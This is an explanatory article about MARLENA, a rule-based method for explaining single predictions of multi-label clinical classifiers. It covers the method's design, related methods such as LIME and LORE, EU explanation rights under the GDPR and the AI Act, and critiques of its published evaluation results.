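# MARLENA: explaining the predictions of multi-label clinical classifiers

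## What problem was MARLENA built to solve, and by whom?

MARLENA (Multi-label Rule-based Explanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine learning model that can give several answers at once, such as several diagnoses for one patient. Cecilia Panigutti, Riccardo Guidotti, Anna Monreale and Dino Pedreschi, researchers in Pisa, presented it at a workshop on health intelligence in 2019. They wanted to show doctors, in one short if-then statement, which facts about the patient led to the model's prediction.

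In *Explaining Multi-Label Black-Box Classifiers for Health Applications*, Panigutti, Guidotti and colleagues use an invented patient and rule to show what an explanation would look like. A model predicts that the patient has diabetes, hypertension and hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid). Under this rule, the model predicts all three diseases if a patient is over 60 and no older than 70, has a body mass index above 36.2, high blood sugar, raised insulin and a blood pressure of 150/100. The rule describes the model's behaviour, not the diseases. Because none of its criteria concerns the thyroid, a doctor who read it would have grounds to question the diagnosis of hypothyroidism.

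### Black boxes, surrogates and rules

A black box is a trained model whose decision process is hidden or too complex for people to follow. The owner may keep the code secret, or the model may have too many parameters for anyone to understand. MARLENA is model-agnostic, meaning it needs only the black box's predictions on the inputs it submits.

A multi-label classifier is a model that can assign several labels, or none, to the same case. Formally, it is a function *b* that takes a case *x* with *m* features and returns a string of *l* zeros and ones, with a one for each label it assigns. The labels it assigns to a case make up the label set. For the invented patient, the string has ones for the three predicted diseases and zeros for every other disease on the model's list.

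A local explanation explains why a model made one particular prediction. Panigutti and colleagues produce one by training a surrogate, a simple, readable model that imitates a black box. The surrogate only has to imitate the black box for cases similar to *x*, the case being explained. This approach assumes that the boundary between predictions may be very intricate across all possible patients, but is simple enough around any one patient for a small model to copy.

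Their surrogate is a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the features. The patient's path through the tree gives a decision rule, an if-then statement that assigns a label set when certain conditions on the features are met. Panigutti and colleagues require that the patient meet these conditions and that the surrogate give the same label set to every case that meets them. If the rule above is shortened to its conditions on age, body mass index and blood sugar, a 63-year-old with an index of 36.5 and high blood sugar meets it, while a 65-year-old with an index of 35 and no high blood sugar does not.

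The second requirement relates the rule to the surrogate rather than to the black box, so if the surrogate imitates the black box poorly, a rule can meet both requirements and still misdescribe the black box.

### Why several labels make this harder

A surrogate needs training cases that are close to the patient but differ in their predictions. If every nearby case gets the same prediction, the tree has nothing to separate. Panigutti calls these two requirements locality and expressiveness in her doctoral thesis, *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications* (2022).

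The demands are fairly easy to reconcile for a yes-or-no model, because only one alternative answer exists and a method can look for the nearest cases that receive it. With *l* labels, each present or absent, there are 2^*l* possible label sets. The datasets in the MARLENA experiments have 14 or 45 labels, which allow 16,384 and about 35 trillion label sets respectively. The largest dataset, a survey of women's health care needs, has 14 labels and 14,644 respondents, so it could not contain every possible label set even if every respondent had a different one.

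Many of those label sets also belong to patients who are very different from the one in question. The nearby cases may well include a patient with diabetes and hypertension but a healthy thyroid, but probably not one with a quite different list of diseases. If a method kept collecting cases until every alternative label set appeared, its neighbourhood would no longer be local. Panigutti treats this as a trade-off that cannot be fully avoided. MARLENA compromises by picking real cases that resemble the patient in their features, their predicted labels or both, generating artificial cases from them, and training the tree on those.

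### LIME and LORE

Two earlier methods had used local surrogates. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published one of them, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in 2016. For tabular data, LIME makes artificial cases by drawing each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and spread in the training data. The black box labels these cases. LIME then fits a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the features, to the labelled cases, counting those nearer the case under study more heavily. The weights in this sum are the explanation, and a large weight means that the feature mattered.

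Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, objected that LIME generates its cases at random, without regard to how many receive each decision from the black box. The linear model may then learn from an unbalanced sample. Their method, LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), generates the artificial cases with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidates over several generations and keeps the fittest. It generates half of the neighbourhood to resemble *x* and receive the same decision, and the other half to resemble *x* and receive the opposite one. LORE then trains a decision tree on both halves.

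LORE explains a prediction with a decision rule, which states the conditions behind it, and counterfactual rules, which state what would have to change for the model to decide differently. In a made-up example, a model refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old with no job and no car. The decision rule is that the applicant is 25 or under, has no job, and is asking for more than 5,000. Under the counterfactual rules, the applicant would get the loan if they were over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less, or if they had a clerk's job and a car. MARLENA kept LORE's decision tree and decision rule but dropped its genetic algorithm and counterfactual rules.

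Panigutti and colleagues say that neither LIME nor LORE can be applied to multi-label black boxes. This is true of LORE as published, because Guidotti and colleagues restrict it to binary decisions, and its division of the neighbourhood into "same" and "opposite" halves makes sense only when there are two possible answers. But the claim is too strong if it means that the methods couldn't be adapted. In *Local Multi-Label Explanations for Random Forest*, Mylonas, Bassiliades and colleagues (2022) list LIME, LORE and Anchors, a rule-based relative of LIME, among the methods that could serve multi-label models "with some modifications". They modified Anchors themselves to explain each predicted label separately. Their opinion carries some weight because one of them, Grigorios Tsoumakas, co-wrote the overview of multi-label classification from which the MARLENA paper takes its notation.

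Explaining one label at a time would give the invented patient three explanations, one per disease, and none would account for the combination. Labels often occur together, as diabetes and hypertension do, and separate explanations can hide this. But a doctor may prefer three separate reasons to a single rule for three diagnoses, especially when one diagnosis looks out of place. Mylonas and colleagues offer both kinds of explanation and note that separate rules can work with fewer features.

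MARLENA added a way to explain the whole label set at once, for any model. Panigutti and colleagues also make the narrower claim that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first model-agnostic attempt at local explanation for multi-label health applications. Mylonas and colleagues do not dispute this in their reply. Radja et al. (2025) still say that explaining multi-label models has received comparatively little attention.

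### The authors and the paper

In 2019 Panigutti was a doctoral student in data science at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa. Guidotti worked at ISTI-CNR, an institute of Italy's National Research Council, and at the University of Pisa, where Monreale and Pedreschi also worked. The university and the institute jointly run the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab), which produced both LORE and MARLENA. SoBigData, a research infrastructure project under the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, partly funded the work.

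Panigutti, Guidotti and colleagues presented *Explaining Multi-label Black-Box Classifiers for Health Applications* at the International Workshop on Health Intelligence in Honolulu, part of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Springer published the paper as a chapter in volume 843 of its series Studies in Computational Intelligence. The method's code page, *MARLENA*, gives the year as 2019, while the University of Pisa's catalogue lists it as 2020.

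Monreale is the third of four authors, and the paper includes no breakdown of their contributions. She had earlier co-written LORE, the source of MARLENA's definition of an explanation and of the idea of reading a rule off a local tree. She also co-wrote the 2018 survey of explanation methods that defined the "outcome explanation problem", of which MARLENA solves a special case.

According to the acknowledgements in Panigutti's thesis, Pedreschi and the legal scholar Giovanni Comandé supervised her doctorate, and Monreale sat on the four-member panel that followed its progress. Panigutti credits Guidotti with the "initial push" that started her research, and thanks Monreale for making time to listen and for four years of support. Panigutti and Monreale later wrote a chapter with Comandé and Pedreschi on the ethical, social and legal issues of deep learning in healthcare. Monreale is not an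 author of Doctor XAI, the 2020 method that Panigutti developed using lessons from MARLENA. This evidence suggests that Monreale was a senior colleague who helped shape the approach and stayed close to the project, but it does not show which parts of MARLENA were her work.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

Panigutti and colleagues also had a legal motive, which the LORE paper shares. They write that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018, introduces for the first time a "right of explanation" for people subject to automated decisions. There they cite a 2017 article in which Sandra Wachter and colleagues deny, in the title, that any such right exists. They also cite a reply of sorts by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Panigutti's supervisor, Comandé, who argue for a "right to legibility". Panigutti and colleagues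 therefore knew of the dispute but presented one side of it as settled law.

Both camps could cite the text of the GDPR. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Article 22 gives them the right to contest such decisions and to have a human intervene, but does not mention explanations. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, which is not binding on its own.

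In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. A complex formula does not satisfy this right, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.

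A short decision rule fits that standard fairly well. But the Court also suggested, in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. LORE provides this information through counterfactual rules, which MARLENA does not produce.

National courts have begun to apply the case law. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, counts three central EU judgments from 2023 and 2025 that limited what credit bureaus may do and strengthened people's rights of access. In October 2026, Germany's top civil court rejected a blanket claim of trade secrecy by SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the bureau must explain how it weighs each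 type of data.

These are all credit cases, and their implications for hospitals are less clear. The right that the Court recognised applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". A doctor who considers a model's suggestion and then makes the diagnosis has not left the decision to a machine. The 2023 judgment, also about SCHUFA, makes that distinction somewhat less clear, because the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A patient whose doctors routinely follow a model's output might try the same argument.

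The newer *EU AI Act* has no such condition. Under Article 86, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a human made the decision. The article covers only systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. It would not cover software that suggests diagnoses, which normally counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, not because of Annex III.

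In July 2026, the European Union's amending package, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed much of the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems will apply from December 2027 and those for regulated products from August 2028. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the right it contains has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, and it is uncertain what anyone could successfully demand before they apply. For a patient like the one in the invented example, whose doctor makes the final diagnosis, neither law yet gives a secure right to the kind of rule that MARLENA produces.

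## How does MARLENA turn one prediction into a rule?

To explain a prediction, MARLENA needs the case *x*, a black box that it can query freely, and a collection of other cases from the same population, from which it picks neighbours for *x*. The collection does not have to be the black box's training data. In their experiments, Panigutti and colleagues used the test cases they wanted to explain.

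### Choosing real neighbours

The *k* existing cases most similar to *x* make up the core real neighbourhood. Panigutti and colleagues set *k* to half the square root of the number of existing cases. They kept 30% of the women's health survey, about 4,400 respondents, for testing, which gives each respondent 33 neighbours.

Two patients can resemble each other in their features or in what the black box predicts for them. The feature distance between *x* and another case *x′* is

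d_f(x, x′) = (s/m) · Hamming(x, x′) + ((m − s)/m) · nEuclidean(x, x′)

where *s* of the *m* features are categorical, such as yes-or-no answers, and the rest are continuous, such as age. Hamming is the share of categorical features on which the two cases differ, and nEuclidean is a distance between 0 and 1 for the continuous ones. The label distance is simpler:

d_l(b(x), b(x′)) = the share of the *l* labels on which the black box's two predictions differ

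The patients' actual diagnoses play no part in it.

For nEuclidean, a footnote in the MARLENA paper points to a function in Wolfram's mathematical software. Zenesini, in *Understand normalized squared euclidean distance?*, a forum thread, quotes its formula:

nEuclidean(u, v) = ½ · ‖(u − ū) − (v − v̄)‖² / (‖u − ū‖² + ‖v − v̄‖²)

Here *u* and *v* are the two cases' lists of continuous values, ū and v̄ are their averages, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares. The ½ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

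The following two invented patients have four features and three possible labels.

| | Patient *x* | Other patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 64 | 44 |
| Body mass index | 40 | 32 |
| High blood sugar | yes | yes |
| Raised insulin | yes | no |
| Predicted labels | diabetes, hypertension, hypothyroidism | diabetes, hypertension |

The continuous values of *x* lie 12 above and 12 below their average of 52, and the other patient's lie 6 above and 6 below their average of 38. These deviations differ by 6 on each feature, so the squared differences add up to 6² + 6² = 72. The denominator is the sum of both patients' squared deviations, 288 + 72 = 360, so nEuclidean is ½ · 72/360 = 0.1. The patients differ on one of the two categorical features, so Hamming is 0.5. The feature distance is ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.3. They differ on one of the three labels, so the label distance is 0.33.

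Because the Wolfram formula subtracts each patient's own average, it puts a 54-year-old with a body mass index of 30 at distance zero from *x* on these two features, even though that patient is ten years younger and much lighter. This matters less when there are many continuous features, since two cases will rarely differ by the same amount on all of them. LORE uses the same function, and its results offer some indirect reassurance. Guidotti and colleagues tried two other distances on a credit dataset and saw no considerable difference. But LORE uses distance to steer its genetic algorithm, not to select real neighbours, so the finding may not carry over to MARLENA.

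### Two ways to combine features and labels

MARLENA-m, the "mixed" version, selects neighbours by merging the α*k* cases closest to *x* in features with the (1 − α)*k* cases closest in predicted labels. With α = 0.7, the value used in most of the experiments, a survey respondent's 33 neighbours would include about 23 chosen by features and 10 by labels.

The second group contributes indirectly. A tree needs examples of different predictions, and these neighbours have the same predicted label set as *x*, or nearly the same. But their features may be quite different from those of *x*, so artificial cases made from them cover a wider area, where the black box is more likely to predict other label sets. A wider area is also less local, and Panigutti warns that a low α can leave the neighbourhood sparse. In practice, the choice of α mattered little.

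MARLENA-u, the "unified" version, ranks every case by one weighted distance and takes the closest *k*:

d_u(x, x′) = (m/(m + l)) · d_f(x, x′) + (l/(m + l)) · d_l(b(x), b(x′))

For the two patients above, this is 4/7 · 0.3 + 3/7 · 0.33, or about 0.31.

MARLENA-u has no α, because the numbers of features and labels determine the weights. On the women's health survey, with 44 features and 14 labels, the labels carry 14/58 of the weight, about 24%. In the clinical text dataset, each of the 1,449 features records whether a word occurs in a report, and the 45 labels are ICD-9 codes, the standard disease codes in hospital records and billing. The labels there carry 45/1,494 of the weight, about 3%.

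The formula gives every label the same weight as every categorical feature, 1/(*m* + *l*). In the clinical text data, a difference in one diagnosis therefore counts as much as a difference in one word. The average report has only 1.25 codes, so two reports with entirely different diagnoses typically differ on two or three labels, which separates them only as much as two or three extra words would. On data like these, MARLENA-u selects neighbours almost entirely by their features, although it was designed to use labels as well.

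### Generating the artificial cases

Thirty-three patients are too few to train a useful tree, so MARLENA generates a synthetic neighbourhood, which contained 1,000 artificial cases in the experiments. It draws these cases at random from the distributions of the features among the real neighbours. The paper doesn't give the details, but Panigutti does in her thesis. For each continuous feature, MARLENA draws values from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same mean and variance as the neighbours. For each categorical feature, it draws values as often as they occur among the neighbours. If 80% of the neighbours have high blood sugar, so will about 800 of the 1,000 artificial patients. Panigutti adds that other kinds of sampling would work.

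MARLENA's artificial patients should stay closer to the patient in question than LIME's, because LIME samples from the distributions of the whole training set. They also take less computation to produce than LORE's, because MARLENA draws them in one pass.

This way of sampling limits what a rule can contain. If every real neighbour has the same value for a feature, every artificial case will have it too, and the tree cannot use that feature to separate the cases. For example, if all the neighbours of the patient with a predicted underactive thyroid had the same result on a thyroid test, the rule could not mention the test, even if the prediction depended heavily on it. A doctor therefore cannot assume that the black box made its prediction without thyroid data just because the rule has no thyroid criterion.

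The black box then labels all the artificial cases. Sometimes it gives them all the same label set, as happened for some clinical reports when the black box was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The surrogate then has no differences to learn, so it becomes a tree with no questions and produces a rule with no conditions. Panigutti attributes this to the forest's poor performance on that dataset, but it can also happen when a case lies far from any boundary between predictions.

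Her remedy is to increase *k* until the artificial cases receive different predictions. For sparse data, where even the nearest neighbours are far away, she recommends reducing *k* to keep the neighbourhood local. The two remedies conflict for a patient in a sparse region whose artificial neighbours all receive the same prediction.

### From the tree to the rule

Panigutti and colleagues train the surrogate with scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library. According to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide, the algorithm tries every feature at each step and, for each one, every threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the data. It splits the cases using the feature and threshold that leave the resulting groups least mixed, then repeats the process within each group.

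Gini impurity is a common measure of how mixed a group is. For a single label, it equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cases with that label. It is 0.5 when half the cases have the label and 0 when all or none do. scikit-learn handles several labels with one tree by storing a prediction for every label at each end point, or leaf, and averaging the reduction in impurity over the labels.

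Suppose each of three diseases, including hypertension, affects half the artificial patients. One question perfectly separates patients with hypertension from those without it, which reduces impurity by 0.5 for that label and by 0 for the other two, an average of 0.17. Another question reduces impurity by 0.2 for all three labels. The algorithm chooses the second question because its average is higher. The conditions in a rule are therefore not tied to particular diseases, so a doctor can see which facts led to the combination of three diagnoses, but not which of them led to the diagnosis of hypertension.

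MARLENA extracts the rule by following *x* through the tree from the first question, the root, to a leaf. The answers along the way become the rule's conditions, and the leaf's labels become its prediction. The rule always gives the same labels as the tree, but the black box may give different ones.

Even the label set in the rule is the tree's prediction for *x*, not the black box's. If the black box predicts diabetes and hypertension but the tree predicts only diabetes, MARLENA produces a rule for diabetes alone, which explains a prediction the black box didn't make. Comparing the two label sets for *x* would expose this mistake, but it wouldn't show whether the models disagree about other cases that meet the rule's conditions.

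### An example from the code

Panigutti and colleagues include a small example in their code repository, with 200 cases, two features and two labels. The black box is AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers. They use MARLENA-m to explain one case to which the black box assigns both labels, with *k* = 10, α = 0.7 and 500 artificial cases. MARLENA-m therefore picks ten real neighbours, the seven closest in features and the three closest in labels.

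The printed rule has 18 conditions, which looks hopeless as an explanation. But the tree asks about the same two features again and again, and most of the answers are redundant. Eight conditions set an upper limit on feature_two, for instance, and only the lowest limit, 19.03, has any effect. The whole rule reduces to two intervals:

- feature_one is above 24.46 and no higher than 28.26
- feature_two is above 18.88 and no higher than 19.03

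A user would have to do this simplification by hand, because the code prints every question on the path.

Even the short version is less informative than it looks. The data come from scikit-learn's *make_multilabel_classification*, a function that simulates documents and counts the words in them, so every real case has whole numbers. The first interval contains 25, 26, 27 and 28, and the second contains only 19, so the rule covers only four possible combinations of word counts. The rule is local, but the user learns very little from it about how the black box treats similar documents.

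The list is long partly because of the sampling. Normal distributions produce fractions, so the artificial cases include documents in which a word occurs 18.8 or 19.05 times. The tree tested whether feature_two was at most 19.48, 19.44, 19.08 and 19.03. Word counts in real documents are whole numbers, so any real document would pass all four tests or fail all four, and the extra tests only separate documents that cannot exist.

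The code also reports perfect scores of 1.0 on two measures of quality, hit and fidelity. Hit is the share of labels on which the tree and the black box agree for *x*, so the tree reproduced both of the black box's labels. Fidelity uses the F1 score, which balances missed labels against wrongly added ones, to measure how well their predictions match over a set of cases, here the artificial ones. The fidelity score is weak evidence because the tree learned from those same cases, and a tree with enough questions can memorise its training data. scikit-learn's documentation contains a warning about this and a suggestion to start with a limit of three levels of questions, whereas the path in the example has 18.

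### Unrealistic patients

Documents with fractional word counts are a mild case of a wider problem. MARLENA draws each feature independently, so it reproduces how common each value is among the neighbours but not which values occur together. If a third of a woman's neighbours are pregnant and another third are past menopause, about a ninth of the artificial women will be both. Similarly, if half the neighbouring clinical reports contain both "urinary" and "tract" and the rest contain neither, about half the artificial reports will contain only one of the two words.

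The black box will label these impossible cases like any others, but it learned from real patients, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary. The tree then imitates those predictions, which can affect the conditions in a real patient's rule. In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger make this criticism of LIME, arguing that explanations suffer when the altered cases fall outside the distribution of the real data. Drawing values from nearby patients reduces this risk for MARLENA because each value tends to be plausible for *x* on its own, but it does nothing to keep the combinations plausible.

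MARLENA samples each feature independently. Panigutti lists this among the lessons of the method and acknowledges that it ignores important relationships between features. To address this, she built a separate method, Doctor XAI, which uses a hierarchy of diseases to alter related diagnoses together.

### Different rules for the same patient

Because the artificial cases are random, running MARLENA twice on the same patient can produce two different rules. Using a decision tree makes this worse, since MARLENA trains the tree on new data every time. According to scikit-learn's documentation, small variations in the data can result in a completely different tree. The repository example prints the same rule on every run because it fixes the starting point of the random number generator. A different starting point might have produced a different, equally valid rule.

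Two different rules can both describe the black box accurately. For example, a 65-year-old with high blood sugar can meet one rule about age and another about blood sugar. But a doctor who receives only one of these rules won't know that the other exists, and a doctor who receives them on different days may reasonably stop trusting both.

Panigutti agrees that stability matters in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, but says it was not the main focus of her thesis and remains an open problem. She suggests generating several synthetic neighbourhoods for the same patient and merging the resulting explanations, though this would take considerably longer. Ten neighbourhoods of 1,000 cases each would require querying the black box 10,000 times and building ten trees to explain a single prediction. She does not specify how to merge the rules, which could be difficult when they involve different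 features.

She also considers two alternatives from other researchers. The first trains the surrogate only on real cases, which removes the randomness of sampling. In her later experiments with Doctor XAI, however, this generally made the surrogate less faithful to the black box. The second generates the artificial cases in a latent space, a compressed representation of the data that a model learns. This could also preserve the relationships between features, but the dimensions of such a space rarely have a clear meaning, so the explanation would depend on a second model that is itself hard to understand.

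## How faithful and how short are its explanations?

Panigutti and colleagues tested MARLENA on yeast genes, answers to a women's health survey, and clinical texts. Only the texts come from patient records. None of these tasks closely resembles their invented example, in which a model diagnoses a patient from age, weight and blood tests.

### The datasets

| | Yeast genes | Women's health survey | Clinical texts |
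|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,417 | 14,644 | 978 |
| Features | 117 | 44 | 1,449 |
| Possible labels | 14 | 14 | 45 |
| Average labels per case | 4.24 | 3.53 | 1.25 |

In the yeast data, the features describe a gene's activity and evolutionary history, and the labels are its functions in the cell.

Panigutti and colleagues write that a US non-profit organisation gathered the survey data, without naming the organisation. The description fits a competition that Planned Parenthood (2015) announced, in which data scientists predicted women's health care decisions from the National Survey of Family Growth. If this is the source, a government agency collected the answers, according to the rules on the competition's web page, DrivenData's *Countable Care* (2015). The labels would then record which reproductive health services women used, which depends on insurance and circumstances as well as health.

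*A Shared Task Involving Multi-label Classification of Clinical Free Text* (Pestian, Brew and colleagues, 2007) describes the source of the texts, a year of outpatient chest X-ray and kidney imaging reports from a children's hospital in Cincinnati. The hospital's coders and two outside companies each assigned ICD-9 codes to every report, and the researchers kept the codes that at least two of the three had chosen. In radiology, these codes justify the procedure, so a model trained on them learns a billing task that overlaps with diagnosis.

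Only 94 of the 35 trillion possible label sets occur in the data that Pestian and colleagues released, so the problem that motivated MARLENA, the huge number of possible label sets, was much milder in this dataset. Pestian and colleagues split the reports into 978 for training and 976 for testing. Panigutti and colleagues say they used this split but list 978 reports in total, so it is unclear how many they explained.

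### Black boxes and measures

Panigutti and colleagues trained three black boxes on each dataset: a random forest, a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between cases with and without a label) and a multi-layer perceptron (a basic neural network). Their F1 scores against the true labels were 0.62 to 0.64 on the genes and 0.71 or 0.72 on the survey. On the texts, the support vector machine scored 0.79 and the network 0.77, but the forest only 0.37. The researchers then stopped using the true labels, because a surrogate should copy a black box's mistakes too.

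The F1 score they use for fidelity is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the labels that both the tree and the black box assign, FP those that only the tree assigns, and FN those that only the black box assigns. Suppose the black box assigns three of 14 labels, and the tree assigns two of those and one other. F1 is 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. Hit, the share of labels on which they agree for the case being explained, is 12/14, or 0.86. Hit is higher because it also gives credit for the ten labels that neither assigns.

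Panigutti uses rule length, the number of conditions in a rule, to measure how comprehensible an explanation is, reasoning that long rules are hard to follow. No doctors read the rules in these tests, and the 2019 paper leaves evaluation by experts to future work.

### How well do the trees match the black boxes?

On the artificial cases, average fidelity ranged from 0.72 to 0.95, depending on the dataset, the black box and the version of MARLENA. Fidelity on real neighbours is a better test because the trees did not learn from them. It was 0.86 to 0.90 on the genes and 0.81 to 0.97 on the texts. On the survey, it was 0.87 or 0.89 for the random forest but only 0.57 to 0.62 for the other two black boxes.

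Panigutti and colleagues attribute this to scattered neighbours. They measured how far the real neighbours lie from the centre of their neighbourhood and found that they were most scattered in the survey. A tree trained on artificial cases from a neighbourhood this scattered is no longer local.

This can only be part of the explanation. MARLENA-m picks about 23 of a respondent's 33 neighbours by their features alone, so those 23 are the same for every black box. The random forest's neighbourhoods must therefore have been nearly as scattered as the others, yet MARLENA's decision trees imitated the forest well. Perhaps the forest gives similar respondents more similar predictions than the other two models do, which would make it easier to imitate from a scattered sample.

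It is also not entirely clear which cases the score covers. Panigutti and colleagues define it as fidelity on the core real neighbourhood, but their definition uses the symbol they use elsewhere for the whole collection of existing cases. If they computed it over the whole collection, the low scores are less worrying, since a local tree does not have to match the black box for distant cases.

Neither version of MARLENA was clearly better. MARLENA-m usually did slightly better on artificial cases, while MARLENA-u did better on the real clinical texts. Changing α, the share of MARLENA-m's neighbours chosen by features, made no noticeable difference to hit or to fidelity on real cases in the yeast and survey data. Panigutti admits in her thesis that this contradicts the hypothesis behind the method, and concludes that neighbours chosen by features seem to be enough. If she is right, using labels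 to choose neighbours, the part of MARLENA designed specifically for multi-label data, adds little.

The averages also leave out the clinical texts for which the random forest gave every artificial case the same label set, so that MARLENA produced no rule. Panigutti and colleagues did not report how many texts this excluded. The number could be large, because a forest with an F1 score of 0.37 probably assigned no codes to many texts.

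### Comparison with one global tree

As a baseline, Panigutti and colleagues trained a single decision tree to imitate the black box on all the test cases at once. The results for MARLENA-m are below, and those for MARLENA-u are similar.

| Data | Black box | Hit, MARLENA-m | Hit, global tree | Conditions, MARLENA-m | Conditions, global tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Random forest | 0.97 | 0.98 | 2.92 | 9.09 |
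| Genes | Support vector machine | 0.95 | 0.93 | 3.29 | 5.68 |
| Genes | Neural network | 0.97 | 0.94 | 2.44 | 6.70 |
| Survey | Random forest | 0.95 | 0.99 | 4.30 | 13.20 |
| Survey | Support vector machine | 0.87 | 0.99 | 4.31 | 16.30 |
| Survey | Neural network | 0.82 | 0.99 | 2.93 | 14.85 |
| Texts | Random forest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 7.70 |
| Texts | Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5.35 | 11.76 |
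| Texts | Neural network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.58 | 10.77 |

MARLENA's rules are much shorter everywhere. On the genes, this costs almost nothing, and for two black boxes MARLENA also has the better hit.

On the survey, shortening the rules loses a lot of faithfulness. With the neural network, a rule has about three conditions instead of 15, but a hit of 0.82 means the tree gets about 2.5 of the 14 labels wrong. The average respondent has only 3.53 labels. If the network assigns about that many, a rule that assigned no labels would score 1 − 3.53/14, or 0.75, which is not far below MARLENA's result.

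The hit had a reported standard deviation of 0.13. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values can lie a given distance above the mean, implies that at most about a third of the rules could have had a perfect hit. Most of the rules therefore explained a label set that the network had not predicted.

By the same calculation, the near-perfect hits on the clinical texts are weak evidence of faithfulness. If the black box assigns as few codes as the data contain, a rule that assigned none would score 1 − 1.25/45, or about 0.97, only 0.03 below a perfect explanation. Even a hit of 0.99 means an average of 0.45 wrong codes per report, when the average report has 1.25 codes. Fidelity is more informative for these data because it uses F1, which gives no credit for codes that both models leave out.

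The global tree had an advantage too, since Panigutti and colleagues trained it on the same cases it had to explain. It could have memorised them, so its hit of 0.99 on the survey does not show how it would do on new respondents. They attribute its high scores to small datasets with few labels per case. But a tree also needs many questions to memorise cases, which makes its rules longer. The comparison therefore favours the global tree on hit and probably disadvantages it on length. Testing a shallower global tree on new cases would have been fairer, but they report no such test.

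### The kidney example

Panigutti and colleagues also compare two rules for the same clinical text. The support vector machine predicted urinary incontinence and hydronephrosis (kidney swelling caused by trapped urine), and both decision trees made the same predictions.

| | MARLENA-m | Global tree |
|---|---|---|
| Words present | hydronephrosis, pyelectasis, normal, mild | hydronephrosis, pyelectasis, follow |
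| Words absent | duplication, reflux | reflux, cough, tract, neurogenic, hydroureter, evaluate |

Pyelectasis is a widening of the part of the kidney where urine collects. Panigutti and colleagues find the global tree's rule longer than MARLENA's, and more confusing because "cough" has nothing to do with kidneys and words like "evaluate" are generic. MARLENA's rule is easier to read, though "normal" is nearly as generic.

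The condition about coughing makes more sense once you know that the collection mixes chest X-ray reports with kidney reports, and the word "cough" is a quick way to tell them apart. A global tree has to make that distinction somewhere. MARLENA can skip it if the neighbours are all kidney reports, which is an advantage of a local explanation.

Neither rule gives an obvious reason for predicting incontinence. The word "hydronephrosis" clearly supports the diagnosis of the same name, but a doctor would have to guess which of the other words, if any, led to the prediction of incontinence.

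### A test by a rival group

In 2022, Mylonas and colleagues compared MARLENA with their own method, an extension of LionForests that explains only random forests. They also included a global tree and a local tree as simple baselines. The four datasets are all non-medical: the food trucks that 407 people eat from, 1,060 records of river water quality in Slovenia, the colours on 194 national flags, and 339 simulated machine failures.

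They measured precision, the share of cases that meet a rule's conditions for which the rule is correct. Unlike hit, precision can show when a rule is right about the case being explained but wrong about similar ones. Each table cell gives the average number of conditions, then the precision.

| Data | MARLENA | Local tree | Global tree | LionForests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks | 4.42; 0.73 | 6.96; 0.75 | 7.81; 0.77 | 20.32; 1.00 |
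| Water quality | 5.97; 0.62 | 6.67; 0.65 | 8.78; 0.66 | 16.36; 1.00 |
| Flags | 4.41; 0.85 | 5.31; 0.91 | 5.22; 0.90 | 18.24; 1.00 |
| Machine failures | 2.52; 0.75 | 3.41; 0.94 | 3.62; 0.92 | 4.92; 1.00 |

MARLENA had the shortest rules and the lowest precision on every dataset. The precision gap between MARLENA and the two baseline trees was small compared with the variation between test runs on the food truck and water quality datasets. The gap was large on the machine failure dataset, where the baseline trees' rules were only about one condition longer. MARLENA's rules also applied to the most cases, between 5% and 33%, and took 0.8 to 2.4 seconds to produce.

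Mylonas and colleagues had an interest in the outcome and do not state which settings they used for MARLENA. Small datasets may also have put it at a disadvantage, since its usual formula would provide only seven real neighbours even with the full set of 194 flags. Still, their finding fits the 2019 results on the survey, where MARLENA also traded accuracy for shorter rules.

They illustrate the problem with one machine. The forest predicts that it will have a tool wear failure, a power failure and an overstrain failure. MARLENA's rule gives three conditions for this combination:

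- the air temperature is at most 303 kelvin
- the rotational speed is at most 1,382.4 revolutions per minute
- the machine type is above 2.97, which in practice means type 3

When Mylonas and colleagues raised the air temperature from 300.7 to 302 kelvin, the machine still met all three conditions, but the forest now predicted only the overstrain failure. The rule also has no condition on torque, the twisting force on the tool, and lowering it from 65.3 to 50 newton metres changed the prediction in the same way. A user who trusted the rule would have wrongly expected the prediction to stay the same in both cases.

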